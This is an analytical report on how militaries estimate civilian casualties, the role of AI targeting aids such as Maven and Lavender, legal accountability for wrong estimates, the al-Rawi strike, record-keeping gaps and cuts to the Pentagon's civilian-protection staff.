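The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found them "effective or useful". The change may have been smaller than it sounds, since who could approve a strike still depended on how many civilian casualties it might cause, according to military authors in Just Security. The current instruction, dated July 2024, isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether a formal cut-off has returned.

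Several people who work on civilian harm regretted the removal of the cut-off. Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch said that a cut-off at least makes people discuss which casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, claimed there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to less harm, though the article cites no figures for this. David Deptula, the retired general, objected that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond the law and prolongs wars, which gives groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the Pentagon in 2003, argued that a cut-off serves little purpose if nobody has tested the estimate that staff compare with it.

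### Lawful and unlawful strikes below the limit

A cut-off, set at five in these invented cases, determines who decides on a strike. It does not account for the target's value, so it can't determine whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

| Strike | Forecast civilian deaths | Within the cut-off? | Legal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a lookout at a post that his group is about to abandon | 4 | Yes | Four deaths may be excessive for so little advantage |
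| Bomb a depot at noon when midnight would do as well | 4 (0 at midnight) | Yes | The attacker has skipped a feasible precaution |
| Attack a car on the word of one unreliable informant | 0 | Yes | The attacker has not done enough to verify the target |
| Destroy a launcher about to fire on a crowded town | 8 | No | Perhaps none, but a more senior person must decide |

American guidance makes this distinction, but not always clearly. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, combines in a single question whether the expected harm is excessive and whether the strike must be referred to a higher commander. Someone working quickly could answer the second part, which only requires comparing two numbers, and think they had also answered the first. The military authors in Just Security treat the two separately,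 writing that the estimate helps determine whether the attack can go ahead and, if so, who may approve it.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total for a campaign. With an allowance of 15 deaths per strike, a force that carries out 1,000 strikes could kill 15,000 civilians without exceeding the limit.

### Do computed figures displace judgement?

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that estimates and cut-offs have gradually changed how commanders understand the law, and that AI will speed this up. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

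1. The law puts constant care and precautions first. Proportionality is a last safeguard for harm that remains after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution.
2. Armed forces have long preferred what they can count. In Vietnam, the American military rated villages with a statistical system that relied on subjective and manipulated data. Casualty estimates and cut-offs continue this habit.
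3. A number leaves out harm that is hard to count, such as trauma, displacement and lost livelihoods. It also makes some civilian deaths look acceptable from the start, so staff look for harm within the limit when they should be trying to avoid it.
4. AI produces more figures, faster, and may show a commander a few recommended options without revealing what the software rejected. The commander anchors on the figures, stops questioning them and eventually loses the skill to do so.
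5. The level of harm accepted in one round of targeting influences the next. Over time forces tolerate more deaths and demand less evidence about targets.

Dorsey accepts that software can inform a commander, but she fears decisions that look justified because a computer produced the figure, even though nobody has made the judgement the law requires.

The first step follows from the order of the duties in Article 57, and the third describes a real gap in the American worksheet. The evidence for the later steps is thinner. Dorsey's example of lost skill comes from medicine, where a study found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI. The officers in Statman and colleagues' experiment showed no detectable anchoring. The fifth step is plausible, but testing it would require records of estimates and approvals over several years, which no military has published.

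One reply is that commanders have always needed estimates. Gersten said that before 2001 proportionality was "largely a judgment call", sometimes made by a single pilot. That pilot also had to guess how many people were in a building, but nobody else could see the guess. If the pilot records an estimate of 2 people and investigators later find 16 bodies, they can ask how the pilot reached that estimate.

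Unaided judgement is not always more humane. B., the senior Israeli officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His point about grief and anger is fair, but it is a weaker defence of the reported practice, because he also said he had added nothing to the decision except a stamp of approval.

Dorsey's own proposals depend on recorded estimates. She wants forces to measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike, compare the results, and train commanders on past cases. So she disagrees with people who favour explicit figures mainly about whether a figure should settle the decision.

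The case for explicit figures is sound only if someone compares them with actual death tolls. Without that check, they have most of the disadvantages that Dorsey describes and few of the advantages that their defenders claim. Howard told Defense Daily that it was "generally not practical" to produce statistics isolating how well one estimating tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA replied that such statistics were practical and necessary. Lewis's position is stronger, because comparing a forecast with a death toll does not require isolating the tool's effect.

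### "Statistical proportionality"

In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly estimated the number of people in a house from phone activity across a whole district. Just Security calls this "statistical proportionality" and argues that the way Israel used it broke the duty to take feasible precautions before and after strikes. The article does not object to statistics as such, and a rough model may be better than nothing if a force can't get anything else in time.

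Its first objection is that Israel could usually have obtained something better. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Israel's Supreme Court also required thoroughly verified information in its ruling on targeted killings. An Israeli commission examined the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, in which 14 bystanders also died. It found that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had devoted proper resources to estimating the harm.

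The duty applies to each attack, so a general permission to rely on the model can't be lawful where officers could reasonably have checked a particular house. The likely defence is that better intelligence was not feasible, and Just Security accepts that this may be true of some strikes, perhaps many. But the article also says that Israel can put any building in Gaza under surveillance within minutes, or even seconds.

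Having drones overhead does not prove that one was free to check every house. Suppose a force plans to strike 300 houses a day and can spare ten drones, each watching one house at a time for an hour. The drones could cover 240 houses a day, leaving 60 unchecked. The force could say that checking those 60 was not feasible, but only because it had decided to strike 300 houses that day. An attack on a junior militant asleep at home can usually wait until a drone is free, but an attack on one about to fire a rocket can't. The claim that checking was not feasible is therefore strongest for urgent strikes and weakest for the planned bombing of homes, which is where the officers said the model mattered most.

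The second objection is that the military ignored warnings about the method and rarely counted the dead. Its legal basis is weaker. Just Security concedes that no treaty clearly requires a review after each attack, and that state practice has not made reviews a customary duty. A political declaration on explosive weapons, endorsed by 88 states, encourages them to record civilian casualties but isn't binding. The article relies instead on the duty of constant care, which the Israeli definition of precautions omits.

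Once colleagues and allies have repeatedly warned that a model is inaccurate, a reasonable commander should know that its figures may be far too low. Continuing to approve strikes based on those figures is then hard to defend under the ordinary test of what the attacker should have known, whether or not the law requires a separate review.

Officers reportedly applied the same statistical reasoning to identity. A source who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that "mistakes were treated statistically" because officers knew the machine was usually right, even if they were not sure about a particular person. Another officer defended this for junior militants, saying that in war there was no time to examine each one. But the duty to verify applies to the target of each attack. A 90% success rate across a list is evidence about everyone on it, but it does not justify skipping a further check that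 could show whether a particular person is among the other 10%.

### What an estimate should state

The law sets no format for an estimate, but a commander can't apply the duties in Article 57 without knowing how reliable the figure is. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the law doesn't demand one fixed level of certainty for every attack. If the acceptable level of doubt varies with the circumstances, the commander has to know how much doubt there is.

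American practice already includes part of this. The 2009 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction required analysts to note all their assumptions when they briefed the commander and to keep them in the target file. Images were to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested the area had changed. The age of the population data also matters. Garlasco told Defense Daily that his team relied on old census figures for Iraq in 2003, so analysts could have paired a recent image of a building with a very outdated count of the people in it.

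An estimate for the truck strike might include the following. The 30% chance of misidentification is invented, like the rest.

| Item | Entry for the small missile | Duty it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.6 expected deaths if four people are in the house, 1.5 if ten are | Proportionality |
| Age of the data | Picture taken 14 minutes ago; nobody has checked who was already inside | Verification and precautions |
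| Exclusions | Passers-by; rockets on the truck exploding; damage to the house | Proportionality and precautions |
| Chance of misidentification | About 30%; if wrong, the two men in the truck are also civilians | Verification |
| Alternatives | Wait for the truck to leave; send a second drone | Precautions |

The protocol has no exception for harm that a method leaves out. If staff know that the truck is carrying rockets, they can foresee that the missile may set the rockets off beside the house. A commander has to consider that danger even though the American method assigns it no number. The law also required the planners of the Hawija strike to consider the explosives they knew were in the factory.

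A low forecast of bystander deaths does not make up for weak evidence about the target. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a truck has been misidentified as a target, and a second drone could reduce that chance to 5% before the truck moves. The duty to verify requires the commander to send the second drone.

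## Who answers for a wrong estimate

Suppose the commander in the hypothetical truck strike never sends the second drone, and the two men in the truck turn out to be farmers. Their families might blame the state whose forces fired the missile, the commander who approved it, the analyst who passed on the software's figures, or the company that supplied the software. The law requires different proof against each of them.

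### The state

A state answers for what its armed forces do. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its forces, and liable to pay compensation for breaches "if the case demands". General international law also holds states outside the protocol, such as the United States, responsible for their armed forces. The state is responsible if its forces carried out the attack and the attack broke a rule, such as the duty to verify the target, even if nobody identifies a guilty soldier.

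A state cannot excuse a breach by blaming the software, because its forces chose to use it. But the software can make the breach harder to prove. Whether the forces took every feasible precaution depends partly on what the screen showed and how old the data was, and the state holds those records.

A family may also have no court to go to. The main American policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. Under the policy, commanders decide whether to offer condolences, payments or medical care.

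### The commander

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors who charge a commander over his or her own order must show that the commander meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. For crimes by subordinates, they must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty. American military law can also punish lesser failures, such as negligent dereliction of duty.

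A low estimate from a machine helps a commander accused of a war crime. If the screen showed 0.6 expected deaths and ten people died, prosecutors would have to prove that the commander knew the figure was wrong. Under the reasonable-commander test, which covers what an attacker should have known, such a strike can be unlawful without being a war crime. But prosecutors could also use the system's log, for example to show that the commander had read several warnings that the software undercounted people indoors.

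### The analyst or operator

An analyst's responsibility depends largely on what the job required. An analyst who invents a count or hides a warning is clearly at fault, but one who enters the software's count of two people without checking it may have followed the procedure exactly.

Investigators need to know what the analyst could see and what training, orders and time the analyst had. If superiors allowed 20 seconds for each target, and checking the civilian count would have taken ten minutes, most of the fault lies with whoever set the pace. Without a record of the time allowed, investigators cannot tell a rushed approval from a careful one.

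### The supplier

To win damages from a supplier, a family would normally have to show that a defect in the software caused the death. American law makes such claims very difficult to win when they involve military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

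*Koohi v. United States* (1992) concerned a computer-aided identification by a warship rather than a drone. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for a military aircraft. Relatives of some of the dead sued the government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims, largely because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime.

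Targeting software adds a problem because the buyer can change how it behaves. An armed force may choose the threshold, retrain the detector or connect it to an old database. Palantir has said it was not responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. To show that the software was at fault, a lawyer would need the exact version and inputs used that day.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn, and whose makers and users can't fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

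1. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target.
2. The commander is not to blame for a choice that he or she could neither predict nor control.
3. The machine can't be to blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. So there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible, and using such a weapon is wrong.

The usual view is that the commander is always accountable for a wrong estimate. This is American policy, since the Department of Defense instruction states that the heads of its major commands "always retain the ultimate authority and accountability" for operations under them.

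Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "answer". A commander can be answerable because of their job, which means explaining what happened, correcting it and perhaps resigning. A commander is to blame only if they were personally at fault. The instruction settles who is answerable in the first sense, but it can't show that a particular commander did anything wrong.

Civilian deaths for which nobody was held responsible were common before AI. After the Kabul strike killed ten civilians, the Pentagon announced in December 2021 that it would punish nobody. Central Command's investigation of the 2023 strike that killed the Syrian farmer Lutfi Hassan Masto found "several issues that could be improved" but concluded that the strike had complied with the law and with policy, according to ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*. No public finding attributes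 either mistake to software.

Software can make such cases more common by adding steps to the process. Suppose a strike depends on five assumptions, one each from a database clerk, a software developer, two analysts and a commander. If each assumption has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one strike in four would rest on at least one false assumption, even though each person had good reason to be fairly confident.

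Somebody still decided that a process with those odds was good enough. Sparrow's second step is weak because a commander who can't predict a weapon's choices can still decide not to launch it, or to launch it only where few civilians are present. Officials who field software without testing it in the relevant terrain also make a choice that others can judge. When software only advises, people still make the decisions that lead to a death. The gap in responsibility is then mainly a lack of proof, because outsiders often can't establish who knew what.

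### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three American troops at a base in Jordan. One strike destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. It also killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who had just stepped out of his home. His brother Anmar, a nurse, identified the remains.

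The main account is a joint investigation from March 2026, published by Airwars and in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). Neither version says whether a drone or a crewed aircraft fired.

Later in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets that night. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. In December 2024, the military accepted that the night's strikes had probably killed two civilians. Al-Rawi's family received a two-line letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. Anmar said the family had received no payment from the US military.

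When the journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

The two answers could both be true, but if the records don't show which strikes used AI, finding no sign of it in one file is almost no evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American casualty assessments and reports that none examined the technology used to select the target.

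Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that the second answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. That may go too far, since the records could exist somewhere the spokesperson did not look, although the military had two years and a formal investigation to find them.

According to the investigation, al-Rawi is apparently the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. His death is well documented, but it is unclear what part AI played in it. Moore described the wave of strikes as a whole, and software that flagged a possible threat may not have affected the count of bystanders.

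His status as a civilian is also slightly less certain than the letter suggests. According to Airwars' incident file, most sources, including people its researchers spoke to, said he and another man killed did not belong to any armed group, but one source listed both as "martyrs" of a brigade.

Central Command also told The Independent that it had found no errors in the vetting or the collateral-damage estimate. The estimate could still have been wrong about al-Rawi. The American method leaves out unknown passers-by, so an analyst could have followed it perfectly and still not counted a man who stepped into the street just before the missile hit.

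### What an investigator needs

The journalists could have answered most of their questions with a few records. The right-hand column shows whether the Department of Defense instruction lists each one in the minimum data that commands must keep about the strikes they review.

| Record | What it would help to establish | In the minimum data? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Whether AI was used, and whether that version had a known fault | No |
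| Inputs and their age | Whether an old picture or database entry misled the staff | No |
| Scores and threshold | How strong the software's evidence appeared | No |
| Estimate shown before the strike | What harm the commander expected | No |
| Name of the approver | Who made the decision | No |
| Time taken to review | Whether anyone could have checked the evidence | No |
| Date, place, units, weapon and target | Which strike caused the harm | Yes |
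| Dead and injured | Whether the estimate was close | Yes, as a range if the number is uncertain |

The list of required items mostly covers the attack and its result, and omits information about how people reached the decision. The list is a minimum, so investigators can ask for more in a full investigation, but they can only get what somebody saved. Some of the omitted information may be in the target file, where, under the 2009 estimating instruction, analysts were supposed to keep a record of their assumptions.

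A separate Joint Chiefs instruction covers combat assessment, the examination of a target after an attack. If forces find signs of civilian casualties during this work, the Department of Defense requires them to report those signs to a special cell at their command. This reporting links the attack to its outcome but does not preserve what the software displayed beforehand.

The instruction also requires commands to remove findings about individuals' accountability before they send lessons from investigations to the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre. This may help staff speak openly about mistakes, but the centre can't see whether the same approver or team keeps making the same error.

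Recording the version, score, estimate, approver and review time would take a few lines of text for each strike. The software already has most of these values when it displays them, so saving them should take little extra work. Secrecy needn't prevent this, because an investigator with the right clearance could read a classified log.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require record-keeping for autonomous weapons, but the rule might not apply to a system like Maven, which is only advisory.

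### Disclosure in Britain

Britain has acknowledged far fewer deaths than the United States, but it gave a clearer account of one of them. On 2 May 2018 the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that a British strike in eastern Syria on 26 March had unintentionally killed a civilian. A Reaper drone was attacking three Islamic State fighters when a motorbike crossed into the area at the last moment.

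That statement came five weeks after the strike and gave a cause. The first American admission covering al-Rawi took almost 11 months. According to Airwars, the United States did not specify in it whether the two deaths occurred in Iraq or in a separate incident in Syria.

For years, however, the motorcyclist was the only civilian Britain admitted killing in its air campaign against Islamic State. The Ministry of Defence maintained that it had seen no evidence of others. The American-led coalition as a whole acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths. Britain carried out only some of the strikes, but it was one of the more active members, and a single civilian death is hard to believe for a long campaign that included heavy bombing in cities.

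The American test, as written, is easier to meet, because the Department of Defense accepts a report if civilian casualties were "more likely than not" and does not require images to confirm it. Commands must normally publish the results every quarter, but they do not have to say whether software helped to choose the target.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon has removed most of the people who apply these American rules. The original reporting shows that the cuts began a year earlier than February 2026, the date Military Times gave. In March 2025, Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* reported that staff at the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm had learned that their office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would close. The full plan would have eliminated more than 160 jobs across the Pentagon and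 its commands.

The reported size of the cuts depends on what each source counted. Fadel and Bowman (2026) give the figures for the whole programme in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* gives those for the centre, summarising The Intercept's reporting. The Intercept (2026) attributes the Central Command figure to the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper.

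| Staff | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole civilian-harm programme | More than 150 | About 24 | About 84% |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 | 90% |

The often-quoted 90% cut to the centre is somewhat higher than The Intercept's count implies. Central Command may have lost more than nine people, because ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* puts the command's full staff in early 2025 at 16.

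Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much, and he later promised "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". According to ProPublica, he asked 11 commands whether to cut the programme's staff by 65%, reduce the programme to a small office in Washington or abolish it. Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest offered, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth made deeper cuts than the nine had recommended.

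An unnamed defence official offered another justification, calling Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. The New Republic writes that Hegseth replaced the staff with AI, but the evidence shows only that the staff left and that an official praised the software. The official's claim is hard to accept after Minab, where some staff wrongly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

The cuts may have put the Pentagon in breach of federal law, which requires it to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2025 it asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department might not be complying with its own policy (DoD OIG, 2026). The programme's senior committee had not met between December 2024 and September 2025. The Army had stopped paying for a database that would have stored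 civilian-harm records in a standard form from October 2025.

The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department was complying, because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. He refused to draw up a compliance plan and said the centre and the policy needed to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The department's inspector general answered that the law also requires these bodies to perform particular tasks. The inspector general has the better argument, since the law lists duties such as setting standards for recording data and investigating allegations.

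When Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties from the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, the command responsible had no way to receive it, according to The Intercept. The Pentagon, which was trying to abolish the centre, told Airwars to send the evidence there.

Poor records predate the cuts, however. In 2021, the Defense Department's inspector general found that Central Command applied its casualty-reporting rules inconsistently and that its reviews might contain errors and omissions. Al-Rawi died a year before the cuts began, so they can't explain any failure to record how the strike that killed him was planned.

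Fadel and Bowman reported on 31 August 2026 that a proposal would partly restore the programme, with about 70 people, less than half its former size, but that Hegseth had not approved it. In September, a multinational group on protecting civilians, which the United States had co-founded, met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

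### When a supplier sets limits

Suppliers can try to prevent harm by restricting how customers use their products. Anthropic's language model Claude is used in the Maven Smart System. The company does not permit the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026 it rejected the Pentagon's demands to drop these limits, The Independent reports. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued.

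In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

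There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a developer limit how the military uses its model. A commander can't safely depend on software that a company might alter or withdraw during a war, and voters don't choose the company's executives. But the developer may know better than the buyer where the model fails, and limiting its use is one way to act on that knowledge.

Anthropic's two limits would not have covered most of the errors described so far. If Claude ranks a school near the top of a target list and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is not fully autonomous. A limit meant to prevent this would have to cover advice, for example by barring the model from ranking any target whose records nobody had checked in the past 90 days. To enforce it, the supplier would need either a block in the software or access to the military's logs. A block is the kind of influence that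 the appeals court treated as a risk, and access to the logs would require the military to share some of its most closely guarded records.
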